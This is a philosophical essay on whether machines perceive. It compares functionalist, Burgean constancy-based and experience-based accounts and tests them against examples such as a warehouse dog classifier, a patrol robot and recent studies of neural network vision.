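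Butlin treats AlexNet as a counterexample to a theory of agency. He thinks it meets Dretske's conditions but plainly isn't an agent, so meeting them can't be enough for agency. This is a problem for using the conditions to explain perception only if all perceivers must be agents. A bigger problem is that learning may not settle what a state represents. If every dog in the training pictures had worn a collar, the pattern's correlation with collars would explain why the link survived training just as well as its correlation with dogs.

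### Doing something about what one perceives

Dilworth defines perception by what a system is ready to do, rather than by its history. He argues from evolution that an animal without senses could interact with a predator only once the predator had begun to eat it. Eyes and ears let animals react while the predator is still some way off, and Dilworth thinks this is what perception is for. He says that an organism Z perceives a thing X if and only if X causes a sense organ of Z to cause Z to acquire an X-related disposition, meaning a readiness to interact with X in some way. He then applies the same definition to machines with sensors.

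Z need not act on the disposition. Dilworth says that a paralysed person can still perceive because she can acquire dispositions she cannot exercise, just as salt is soluble even on a planet without water.

Dilworth's first case is a closed-circuit camera that only records. He says it perceives nothing, because it acquires no disposition towards anything it films. If someone later watches the tape and becomes disposed to act on what it shows, she perceives what was filmed, with the camera's help. In another case, a camera photographs speeding cars and a program reads each number plate, looks up the owner's address and posts a fine. Dilworth says that this system, and not just the people who run it, perceives the speeding car. He admits that this example is a little bureaucratic and prefers one in which an art gallery's alarm detects an intruder at night and drops steel shutters to hold him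 until the police come.

Another reason the gallery is a better example is that its shutters trap the same person who set off the sensors, as the definition requires. In the speeding case, the car affects the camera but the fine goes to the owner, who may have lent the car to a friend. A disposition to send the owner a letter is not obviously a disposition towards the car.

On Dilworth's theory, the question of which cause a system perceives has a neat answer. The system perceives the cause it is disposed to act on. If the gallery's microphone were connected to a noise-canceling device instead of the shutters, the same footsteps would produce the same signal, but the system would be responding to sounds and not to intruders. In the warehouse, a program that locks the gate against the dog perceives the dog, while one that only prints "dog" does not.

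Oddly, the theory also seems to imply that the guard perceives the dog when she reads "dog" and goes to check the gate. The dog has caused her, through her eyes, to acquire a disposition towards it, and Dilworth allows causes to work through intermediate steps, as they do with the tape. But she only learns that the dog is there, as she would from a phone call. The definition needs some limit on which causal routes from a thing to a perceiver count as perception, and Dilworth's account of machines does not supply one.

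Dilworth's account also has trouble with mistakes. In one of his examples, the gallery alarm becomes so sensitive that a buzzing fly triggers the shutters, and he says that the system misperceives the fly as an intruder. He attributes the error to how the system uses the signal, since the microphone may be working perfectly. But the same response would be correct in a system designed to shut in flies. It is a mistake here only because the gallery wanted to catch burglars, and Dilworth set out to avoid relying on purposes.

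### Moving the camera

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is exploring one's surroundings with a practical mastery of how sensation changes as one moves. As a person walks towards a dog, its image on her retina grows. The image shifts when she turns her eyes and vanishes when she shuts them. The dog's bark follows different rules, since she still hears it with her eyes shut. According to O'Regan and Noë, knowing how to use the first set of rules is part of what makes her experience one of seeing rather than hearing.

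The warehouse camera is bolted to a wall, and the classifier treats each picture separately, so it has no mastery of this kind. A machine that moves might have some. O'Regan and Noë discussed a missile that follows an aircraft. When the missile speeds up, the aircraft looks larger in its camera, and when the missile turns, the aircraft shifts to one side. The guidance system is built to use both effects. O'Regan and Noë did not think this was enough for visual awareness, which they said also requires using the mastery in thought and planning.

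Dilworth regards such theories as allied with his own view but thinks they leave out the simplest cases. He says that a furnace and a gallery alarm respond to their surroundings but have no practical knowledge of how their sensations change. Whether the theories exclude such devices depends on what "mastery" means. If a control system has mastery whenever it makes good use of the effects of its own actions, a thermostat comes close, because it turns on the heat and its reading rises. If mastery means knowledge of the kind a person has, the theories exclude the thermostat, but their defenders have to explain how a machine could come to know anything.

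### Multiplying matrices and recognising dogs

People who have studied theoretical computer science sometimes think these disputes rest on a confusion about what it means for a machine to do something. Someone who complains that a network "isn't really recognising dogs, just multiplying matrices" assumes that it really does multiply matrices. (A matrix is a table of numbers, and much of a network's computation consists of multiplying matrices.) But the chip contains only changing voltages. We say it multiplies matrices because somebody who wants their product can use it to get it. By the same standard it recognises dogs, because somebody who wants to know whether there is a dog can use it to find out. One could reject both descriptions and speak only of voltages, but there is no good reason to accept that the machine multiplies matrices and deny that it recognises dogs.

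A more formal version of the argument uses reduction. One task reduces to another if a machine that does the second can do the first with little extra computation. According to the argument, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really" doing.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a machine "just" multiplies matrices. It does not answer Searle, who since 1990 has been willing to describe the machine only in terms of its voltages. The formal version also fits the example badly, because a matrix multiplier recognises dogs only if somebody supplies the trained weights, and a trained dog classifier would be a poor tool for multiplying arbitrary matrices. The main problem is that the argument defines what a machine does by what someone could use it for. A farmer can use a barometer to find out whether a storm is coming, but the barometer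 does not expect a storm. The argument shows that the classifier recognises dogs in the sense that a calculator adds, but it leaves open whether perceiving is that kind of task, which the other accounts were meant to settle.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Of these accounts, only O'Regan and Noë's was also meant to explain experience. The others leave open whether a machine with the right states would experience anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues more generally that function determines experience. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He defines a system's functional organisation as the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on inputs from outside. He claims that two systems have the same kind of experiences if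 they have the same organisation, in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for the brain.

Suppose this is false, and a robot with silicon chips in place of your neurons, organised in exactly the same way, would experience nothing. Suppose also that surgeons replace your neurons with these chips one at a time. Each chip receives the signals its neuron received and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. You start with normal experience and, by hypothesis, end with none, so your experience either vanishes all at once or fades.

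Suppose chips replace your neurons one by one until you are a robot. If your experience vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron takes you from a full visual field to nothing. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no other law of nature has such a sudden break. If your experience fades gradually, consider someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, as you would, but he experiences only a dull pink and a distant rumble. He reasons clearly, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot has experience too.

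Searle had imagined the same operation differently. The patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice announce that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this horrified thought to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are only doing what neurons would have done. Others object that some blind patients sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is damaged, unlike Joe's.

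Lerchner can resist the argument at an earlier point, because he thinks that consciousness depends on a system's physical make-up and not on its program. On that view, replacing a neuron with a chip removes a little of the physical process that experience depends on, even if the chip passes on the right signals. This explains why experience would fade, but Lerchner must still explain Joe's judgements. He could say that they fade along with Joe's experience, so that by the end Joe only produces the sounds of someone judging. But Chalmers assumes that a judgement is whatever plays the right part in Joe's thinking, and on that assumption Joe judges as much as he ever did. The argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who are already functionalists about thought than to Lerchner, who is not.

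Some critics doubt that silicon could replace neurons. The forum post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* repeats the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff's complaint that philosophers imagine "cartoon neurons", simple switches that fire or do not, when even a single-celled paramecium can swim and learn. Chalmers had already replied that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation, so if silicon could not copy a neuron, the principle would not be false but would not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells could be conscious.

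Even if the argument succeeds, it does not apply to the warehouse classifier, whose organisation is nothing like a brain's. It also leaves open what to say about a machine that behaves like a person but works differently inside. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a human body whose brain has been replaced by a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up the current state of the senses in the first column of a sheet, sends the muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet named in the third. The sheets are written so that the body does whatever it would have done with its own brain. Most functionalists say this system has no mind, because the processing between input and output is wrong. Pelczar argues that only the relation between the brain's inputs and outputs matters.

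### Thermostats

A furnace thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature of the room and causes the furnace to adjust it. If perceiving takes nothing more, the furnace perceives that the room is cold. Critics of functionalism regard that as absurd, but Dilworth accepts it. He thinks the furnace perceives in a very basic way, and that people resist saying so because they are thinking of everything else that accompanies human perception. The gallery alarm does not know that it has caught anybody, cannot consider what to do next and has no access to its own states. He says such differences are the only reasons for denying that it perceives as a person does.

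One can accept this and treat perception as a matter of degree, with the furnace near the bottom and people near the top. But then "the machine perceives" is a much less interesting claim. Dilworth's fallback position is that there are two kinds of perception, a basic kind that machines can have and a richer kind that involves taking in information about the world. Someone who doubts that the classifier sees the dog presumably doubts that it has the richer kind, and Dilworth does not argue that any machine does.

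Other functionalists try to exclude thermostats from the things that perceive. Requiring that a perceiver be capable of error is not enough to do this. Dilworth's furnace should come on at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and it has gone wrong if a fault makes it wait until 65. But this is an error only by the standard of whoever set it to 70, as with the coin tester in Panama.

Dretske's requirement of learning excludes an ordinary thermostat, because engineers built in the link between its reading and the furnace. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin reports Dennett's objection that it is unclear why the link must come from learning if evolution or design could produce the same one. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count, which Butlin calls simple but unsatisfying. The requirement may also draw the line in the wrong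 place. A thermostat that learned from a series of cold mornings to start the boiler earlier when there is frost would seem to qualify. A chick that pecks at specks on the ground soon after hatching has had little time to learn anything about them, but most people would say that it sees them.

Flexible use separates the cases better. What Hasso does when he hears the bell depends on where he is and what he wants. If he is on the sofa, he goes to the kitchen. If the door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come back in through the garden, or sit in front of his owner and whine. If he isn't hungry, he goes on dozing. Beckermann thinks we can explain this behavior only by supposing that the bell makes Hasso believe there is food in the kitchen. A thermostat has one response to cold, and the classifier that locks the gate has one response to dogs. Beckermann thinks a machine could in principle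 have beliefs in this sense, provided that its sensors reliably put it into the right states and it can also learn to enter those states in response to signs.

Butlin's discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, shows how a machine could acquire some of this flexibility. In a method called Q-learning, the machine keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of

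R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Imagine a patrol robot that sees a dog and drives to the gate. Driving earns nothing, so R is 0, but at the gate the robot can shut the dog out, which it values at 10. If γ is 0.9 and its estimate for driving there was 4, the result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. The robot raises its estimate and becomes more likely to head for the gate the next time it sees a dog. It has learned to do something that brings no reward in itself because of what it can do afterwards. AlexNet could not learn this, Butlin says, because its outputs have no effect on what it receives next.

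A robot like this is much less flexible than Hasso but more flexible than a thermostat, so a functionalist has some reason to say that the robot sees the dog. That reason is weaker if flexible use is a sign of intelligence rather than perception. A frog uses its eyes rigidly, snapping at every small dark thing that moves past it, but few people conclude that it is blind.

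## The view that perceiving means representing stable objects behind changing signals

Around 1960 researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small dark moving spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". If those cells alone controlled the frog's snapping, it would try to eat anything that cast a small dark image. A fly 1 cm long at a distance of 10 cm casts an image as large as that of a bird 10 cm long at a distance of a metre. But Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, cite later experiments in which frogs responded to the size of the object rather than the size of its image, and usually ignored large objects whose images were small only because the objects were far away.

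The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that perceptual constancy of this kind separates perceiving from merely registering a stimulus. He set out the view at length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and more briefly in *Origins of Perception* (2010), a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese as *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"*. By this standard, which does not mention experience, the frog perceives, however rigid its behaviour, but the thermostat does not.

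### One image, many possible causes

When light from a scene passes through a lens, geometry determines what image it will form, but many different scenes could form the same image. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem and considers it the central problem of the psychology of perception.

Suppose a man 1.70 m tall stands 5 m from the guard. The angle he takes up in her field of view is

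θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d)

where h is his height and d his distance, which gives about 19.3 degrees. When he walks back to 10 m, the angle falls to about 9.7 degrees and his image on her retina shrinks by half. She still sees a man of the same height. Yet a toddler 85 cm tall standing at 5 m would also take up 9.7 degrees, and so would a 17-metre statue at 100 m. The image of the man at 10 m therefore fits all three, and indefinitely many others.

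The guard's visual system can settle on a height if it has an estimate of distance. Rearranging the formula gives h = 2d tan(θ/2), so the height is 1.70 m if the distance is 10 m and 0.85 m if it is 5 m. An Ames room produces a wrong estimate of distance. Through a peephole, its far corner looks as near as its near corner, so a grown man in the far corner looks tiny.

Colour raises the same difficulty. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share it reflects. White paper that reflects 90 per cent of 100 units of light sends back 90 units, but so does dark grey paper that reflects 9 per cent of 1,000 units. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe a rule that may help the visual system tell the two papers apart. Under this rule, which comes from a theory by the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and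 colleagues, the system takes the surface that sends back the most light to be white and grades the others against it. The rule often gives the right answer, but it also predicts illusions when nothing in view is white.

Burge holds that such processes are unconscious and automatic. People don't use trigonometry to work out the height of a distant man, and Burge denies that even a part of the brain reasons from the rules as premises. The visual system conforms to the rules much as planets conform to Kepler's laws. The rules favour causes that are common where the animal lives, so the resulting state usually specifies the right cause, but it is wrong when an unusual cause produces the usual signals.

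### From registering to perceiving

Seeing the man as equally tall at 5 m and at 10 m is an example of size constancy. Shape constancy makes a square table look square from the head and from the side, although its image is a different four-sided figure in each case. Lightness constancy keeps a white shirt looking white when its wearer steps into the shade. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge says that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has constancies of this sort. He regards the "if" as trivial, because a perceptual constancy is by definition a perceptual ability. The "only if" is a conjecture based on how scientists explain animals' senses. Bees and spiders have such constancies. Most of taste and smell probably does not, because the response to salt on the tongue follows the saltiness of the food so directly that the system does not need to separate the saltiness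 from other changes in the signal.

On Burge's view, a system can do a lot of computing without perceiving. Some ants wander about in search of food and then walk home in nearly a straight line. If an ant goes 30 m east and then 40 m north, its nest is 50 m away, and its nervous system can keep track of this by adding up the effort of its steps and the strain that turning puts on its joints. Burge says an ant doing only this is not perceiving space, because its nervous system combines signals from its own body without ever separating what is due to the ant from what is due to the world. He calls that separation objectification and thinks constancies carry it out.

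Burge argues that a thermostat doesn't perceive, because we can explain what it does without calling its states accurate or inaccurate. Almost anything can be described in those terms, he says. One could call a planet's present position a good or bad representation of its normal orbit, but astronomers don't need this description to explain where the planet goes. Likewise, if someone holds a hot lamp under a thermostat in a cold room, the temperature of its metal strip explains why the furnace stays off, and calling the thermostat mistaken about the room adds nothing. But to explain why the man in the Ames room looks tiny, a psychologist has to say what distance the visual system assigns to him, and that this distance is wrong. Burge thinks that successful science is our best guide to what exists. Since vision science explains when people see accurately and when they fall into illusions, he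 concludes that some sensory states really are accurate or inaccurate, regardless of how anyone describes them.

The computations take place in parts of the brain, but Burge says that the guard, not any part of her brain, sees the man. Ganson and colleagues report two of his reasons. First, psychologists present their theories as accounts of what animals ordinarily perceive and test them against what people say they see, which would make little sense if the perceptual states belonged only to a subsystem. Second, perception serves activities of the whole animal, such as eating, mating and finding its way, by showing it what to approach and what to avoid. The philosopher John McDowell objects that representations in the brain might make perception possible without being perceptions themselves. His objection is hard to settle by experiment because both sides expect the same results.

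### Whether biological function explains error

Burge rejects Dretske's proposal that a state is wrong when it fails to carry out its function. He thinks this confuses accuracy with usefulness.

Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that a fox causes one time in twenty. The rabbit loses 1 unit of energy if it runs away, and 100 if it stays put when there is a fox. On average, then, it loses 5 units by staying and 1 by running. A rabbit whose alarm goes off at every such rustle will do better than one that waits for proof, although its alarm is wrong nineteen times out of twenty. These false alarms are not biological failures. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge draws the lesson that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

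A defender of functions can reply that the alarm's function is to detect foxes, and that it fails nineteen times even though the rabbit benefits. Burge answers that detection is not itself a biological function, since evolution favours only what detection contributes to the animal's response and so to its survival. This answer seems too quick. Pumping blood also helped animals survive only through what it contributed, yet biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood. Still, the example shows that a false alarm can benefit the rabbit, so a theory that mentions only benefits will not explain error.

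Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, uses this point against Burge. If evolution does not select for accuracy as such, one needs a reason to believe that vision aims at accuracy rather than only at guiding action. Burge's reason is the constancies, but Springle doubts that human vision has them in the form Burge's argument requires. People's answers in experiments depend on the question. When asked how big a distant object really is, they get it about right or guess too large, but when asked how big it looks, they tend to give a size somewhat below the true one. The psychologist Carl Granrud found that apparent size shrinks beyond about 3 m for both adults and children, and that children learn to allow for this between the ages of 5 and 10. He concluded that size constancy at long range is a judgement and not part of perception.

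If Granrud is right, the guard may see the man at 10 m as slightly shorter than before while knowing that he isn't. That would be a bigger problem for the textbook example than for Burge's view. The man's image has halved, but he looks much taller than half his former height, so her visual system must be correcting for most of the change. Her perception would still represent his height, though as slightly less than it is.

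Frogs may be a harder case for Burge, who relies on the way scientists explain things. Springle reports the philosopher Karen Neander's observation that scientists who study frogs and toads seldom say that a brain state represents something wrongly, and instead ask whether the animal's response was appropriate. Wherever this holds, it counts against Burge. Springle suggests that perceptual states may be more like instructions than descriptions, and that they succeed when following them would meet the animal's needs.

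### Constancies that seem too simple

When a fruit fly turns left, its whole view sweeps to the right. If the fly treated this as movement in the world, it would turn to follow it, causing another sweep, and the cycle would repeat. Ganson and colleagues point out that the fly can avoid this by subtraction. If it has turned 10 degrees to the left and the view has moved 10 degrees to the right, the world has stayed still. This looks like a constancy, because the fly treats a direction as the same while the signals change. But the two signals together determine the answer, so the fly's nervous system doesn't have to guess. Burge treats similar cases as computation without representation. Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc, because psychologists do not regard seeing direction as a lesser form of perception.

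They make a similar complaint about distance. People's eyes turn inwards to look at something near. If the eyes are 6.4 cm apart, their lines of sight meet at about 3.7 degrees on an object one metre straight ahead, and at half that angle at two metres. The distance can be calculated from the angle by trigonometry, so again there is no gap to fill. Yet Burge counts this as a constancy, because the visual system can assign the same distance to a red circle and a blue square. He replies that the geometry gives only the place where the eyes are pointing and does not settle whether anything is there. That is true, but it concerns whether there is an object, not how far away the place is.

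If any kind of stability counts as a constancy, constancies are very common. Ganson and colleagues give the example of a drinker who can still taste the juniper in slightly diluted gin. Burge agrees that all senses filter out noise and tolerate some variation. But he says that a genuine constancy is specific to one property of the surroundings, so the corrections for shape differ from those for colour, whereas the averaging in simpler senses works in much the same way for any stimulus. He declines to define the difference further and leaves it to psychologists to find out which abilities are genuine constancies.

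Adams and Maher ask why a constancy should make a state accurate or inaccurate. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, yet it can occur when the body is warm. Burge would say that shivering represents nothing, because it responds to the state of the body and not to something beyond it. But it seems strange for representation to depend on how distant a cause is. Requiring the signals in between to vary doesn't help either, since a ball has a round outline from every side and nobody thinks this stops us from perceiving its shape.

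Adams and Maher suggest that the missing element is the ability to respond to one's own mistakes. A window that ought to be shut cannot respond to being open, and a mechanism that computes size is similarly limited if nothing in it changes when it gets a size wrong. They allow that the mechanism might represent something as part of a larger system. This fits Burge's view fairly well, since he attributes perception to the animal, and an animal that misjudges a jump can look again.

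These disputes matter to the question of machine perception because some constancies are easy to build. A few lines of code can correct the colours of a photograph by assuming that its brightest patch is white, which is close to Gilchrist's rule. If this correction is enough for perceiving colour, then a cheap camera that applies it perceives colour.

### What a classifier keeps constant

The warehouse classifier gives "dog" the highest score whether the dog is near or at the far fence. This stability need not be constancy. A system with size constancy represents the dog's size and gets the same answer at both distances, whereas the classifier may have discarded the information about size. Burge also thinks that vision proper represents a fairly short list of properties, such as shape, colour, motion and place, and that recognising a piano takes further abilities. A high score for "dog" is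 therefore not the best evidence of perception.

For years, researchers measured networks' progress by how often they labelled pictures correctly. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report that in 2012 AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right label for 16.4 per cent of test pictures, compared with 25.8 per cent for the previous year's competition winner. Later networks reduced this to below 1 per cent. Wichmann and Geirhos still judged networks to be promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects, partly because a model can be as accurate as people but make mistakes on different pictures.

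*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch, Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can recognise objects by different cues from those people use. The experiment used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 96 per cent of the time and ResNet-50, a standard network, 22 per cent. Retraining the network on pictures repainted in the styles of various artists, so that texture no longer helped, raised its figure to 81 per cent, which showed that the bias came largely from the training pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that combine vision with language. These models leaned more towards shape than their vision networks did alone,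 and a written instruction could shift the balance, more easily towards texture than towards shape.

Relying more on texture than on outline is not a failure of constancy by Burge's standard, because the texture of elephant skin is as real a property of a surface as its outline. The result is better evidence of which properties a network uses to name things than of whether it represents those properties.

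Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but the system responds to them in the same way. For people, different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built metamers for artificial networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural picture, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The network put the adjusted noise in the same category as the picture. When the researchers matched a late stage, people usually could not tell what the result was meant to be, and other networks often misclassified it.

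A constancy groups signals caused by the same thing. The metamers show that these networks also grouped a picture of a dog with patterns that no dog would produce. This is evidence against the claim that the late stages specify a shape in the world. It is not conclusive, because an animal's visual system also goes wrong on signals that its surroundings never produce, and researchers can't search a brain for such signals as thoroughly as they can search a network.

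### Things out of sight and things turned round

If the dog walks behind a stack of crates, the guard expects it to come out at the other side. The classifier treats each frame separately, so its score for "dog" drops sharply as soon as the dog disappears. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes such networks as tethered to their input, whereas people keep a record of an object while they cannot see it. If a ball goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, people may still see it as the same ball.

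Networks that learn from video can do better. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas, Assran and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on babies, who look longer at impossible events. The researchers showed a network, V-JEPA, pairs of short films in which an object either behaved normally or did something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape behind a screen. V-JEPA had learned to predict hidden parts of videos in its own internal code rather than as pixels, and the researchers measured how far its predictions were from what came next. On one set of films, the impossible version gave the larger error in 98 per cent of pairs. Networks that predicted pixels, and models that answered questions about the films in words, did little better than chance.

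Those films were simple. Later in 2025 Bordes and colleagues published *IntPhys 2*, a harder set with more realistic scenes and moving cameras. Most of the models they tried, including large image-language models, scored close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, while people were nearly always right. Success on the first set therefore may not have reflected a general ability to keep track of objects. These scores date from the middle of 2025, so they don't establish what models can do at the end of 2026.

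Judging shape from different viewpoints is the test nearest to Burge's own examples. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and neural networks do this. In each set of pictures, all but one showed the same object from different angles, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some sets used everyday objects such as chairs, and others used meaningless shapes that nobody could have known beforehand. Over 500 people gave about 35,000 answers on about 2,000 sets, and they beat every network tested by a wide margin.

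The networks in that comparison had learned mostly from single pictures. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen, Karaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network that takes several pictures of a scene and estimates where each camera stood, how far away every visible point is and where the points lie in space. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen and colleagues, 2026) gave the odd-one-out task to networks that had learned from multiple views. Without any training on the task, the best network matched people's accuracy. It made errors on sets similar to those people got wrong, and showed signs of more processing on the sets where people took longer.

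### What a pass would show

For Burge, matching people's scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. A bee perceives flowers but would fail the odd-one-out task, while a program that had memorised the answers would pass even if it perceived nothing. His test is whether explaining how the system works requires saying that its states are right or wrong about things beyond its sensors.

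By this standard, a network that recovers depth and camera position looks much better than the dog classifier. Many scenes could have produced its pictures, and it has learned to favour the likely ones. It separates the effects of the camera's position from those of the scene, which is roughly what Burge means by objectification. It also makes errors that are hard to describe except as misrepresentation. If its camera faces a photograph of a corridor pasted on a wall, it may give a depth of 20 m, and an engineer would explain that it took the wall for a corridor.

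Burge's own argument makes it difficult for him to answer that the standard of accuracy belongs to the engineers, who trained the network by comparing its estimates with measured distances, and means nothing to the network itself. He infers that animals' states are accurate or inaccurate from the success of a science that explains them that way. Ganson and colleagues note that this style of explanation has its roots in machine vision, where researchers wanted a robot to have correct information about its surroundings. It would be odd if the explanation revealed real accuracy in animals but was only a manner of speaking when applied to the machines for which researchers first devised it.

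The network's origin does not obviously rule out perception either. In the interview, Burge says that what a perceptual state represents depends on causal relations to the environment, either in the individual's learning or in the evolution of the system it inherits. A trained network has something like a history of learning, though in many cases it learned only from images taken by other people's cameras. But Adams and Maher read Burge as requiring every sensory state to have a biologically evolved function, and no network has one. Burge would have to say whether a function acquired through training could take its place.

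### Who would be doing the perceiving

The requirement that perception belong to an individual is harder for a program to meet. Burge ties perception to what he calls primitive agency, coordinated behaviour that comes from the whole animal and not just from one of its parts. When a jumping spider sees a fly, for example, it turns, creeps closer and leaps. A network that estimates depth does not belong to any such creature, and is more like a piece of visual cortex than a spider. The same program might serve a hundred warehouses at once from a data centre, and there is no good way to say whether that makes one perceiver, a hundred or none.

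Connecting the program to something that moves is not enough to make it perceive. Springle describes surveillance systems that turn a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what they are following. Their single loop from image to motor is more like an eye reflex than something an animal does.

A patrol robot would be a better candidate. Suppose it uses one estimate of where things are to steer round the crates, follow the dog and return to its charger. Its visual states would then guide the behaviour of the whole machine, and when it misjudged a gap it could back up and try again, which would go some way towards meeting Adams and Maher's demand. But the robot does not eat or mate, and Burge takes his examples of whole-animal activity from biology. Charging has the same place in the robot's day as eating has in the spider's, but a spider that stops eating dies, while a robot with a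 flat battery can be recharged later. The robot has activity in Burge's sense if that activity only has to be coordinated and belong to the whole machine, but not if it must also serve the robot's own needs, which better vision would not give it.

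## The view that perceiving is a kind of experience

Some philosophers think that perceiving is a kind of experience. To see what this implies, compare a bat with a car's parking sensor, which both find things by echo. The sensor sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo. If the echo returns after 10 milliseconds, the wall is about 1.7 m behind the car. A bat compares its cries with their echoes in much the same way, and can tell how far off a moth is, how big it is and which way it is flying. Burge would ask whether each system has perceptual constancies. Philosophers who hold the experience view think it matters most that finding the moth is presumably like something for the bat, while finding the wall is like nothing for the sensor. On their view, the sensor detects the wall but doesn't perceive it.

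The bat example comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel assumed that bats have experience, since they are mammals, but he chose them because their sonar is unlike any human sense. Someone could learn everything about a bat's ears and brain and still not know what finding a moth by sonar is like for the bat. Imagining hanging upside down in an attic tells a person only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. An engineer who explains the parking sensor's timing circuit leaves out nothing similar. Nagel added that a description of what mental states do cannot capture experience, because it might also fit a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. In a footnote, he allowed that such a robot might be impossible.

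Nagel was writing about consciousness, and he did not argue that perceiving requires it. To show that it does, one needs a reason to think that experience is part of perceiving and does not merely accompany it. The best reason comes from comparing the guard at the window with the guard who gets a phone call. Both learn that there is a dog in the yard, and both may go to the gate. But the dog looks some way only to the guard at the window, such as pale under the lamp and a little to the left of the crates. If it didn't look any way to her, she would have only the sort of knowledge the phone call gives. This also explains why the guard who reads "dog" on the screen, the case that caused trouble for Dilworth's definition, sees only the word. The dog does not look any way to her.

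### What a visual experience presents

Searle's theory of seeing, set out in *Intentionality* (1983) and *Seeing Things as They Are* (2015), gives experience a larger role than this. He asks what must be true for a mental state to be accurate. A belief that there is a dog in the yard is true if there is one, but a visual experience of the dog is accurate only if the dog is there and its presence causes that very experience.

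Suppose someone has replaced the window with a perfect screen that is playing last night's recording. By chance, a real dog is now standing where the recorded dog stood. The guard correctly believes that a dog is there, but she does not see the real dog. On Searle's theory, this is because her experience presents a dog as its cause, and the real dog is not causing it.

On this theory, the content of seeing refers to the experience itself, so a system without experience cannot have that content. A classifier would have no visual content at all, rather than the same content as the guard without the feeling.

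Burge and others objected that infants and animals see perfectly well without thinking about their experiences or about causes. Searle answered that they need not think about them, because the causal condition is part of what it takes for the experience to be accurate, whether or not the perceiver could state it. But this answer makes it easier for a machine to meet the condition. An engineer could specify that a dog score is correct only if a dog in front of the camera is causing that very score. If someone fed the camera last night's recording, the score would then be wrong even with a real dog in the yard. Searle would reply that the engineer had to specify this, whereas nobody has to specify when the guard's experience is accurate. That may be true, but the case against the machine then rests on his assumption that only conscious states, or states that could become conscious, have intrinsic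 meaning, and not on the way experience refers to itself.

### Experience as the source of meaning

Since the early 2000s, Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Brian Loar and others have defended a similar assumption, that some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. They call this property phenomenal intentionality. On stronger versions of the view, all other meaning in the mind derives from it.

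One argument for this uses the case of a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, where a computer feeds it exactly the signals that the guard's brain receives. The brain has never had any contact with a dog or a yard. Yet if its experience is just like the guard's, a shaggy, four-legged thing seems to it to be standing a few metres away. Things seem a specific way to the brain and are not that way, so its experience appears to have conditions of accuracy without any of the causal links that functionalists rely on.

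Another argument is that causal links don't determine what a state is about, for example whether the classifier's state is about dogs or their collars. The guard's experience, by contrast, presents a thing in the yard rather than the light on her retina.

But experience leaves some things open too. In the lamplight, a wolf or a good robot dog might look exactly like a dog to her. Whether her experience is of a dog or a lookalike seems to depend on what causes it. Horgan and Tienson accept that links to the outside world matter for kinds of thing such as dogs, and claim only that experience by itself settles such things as shape and position.

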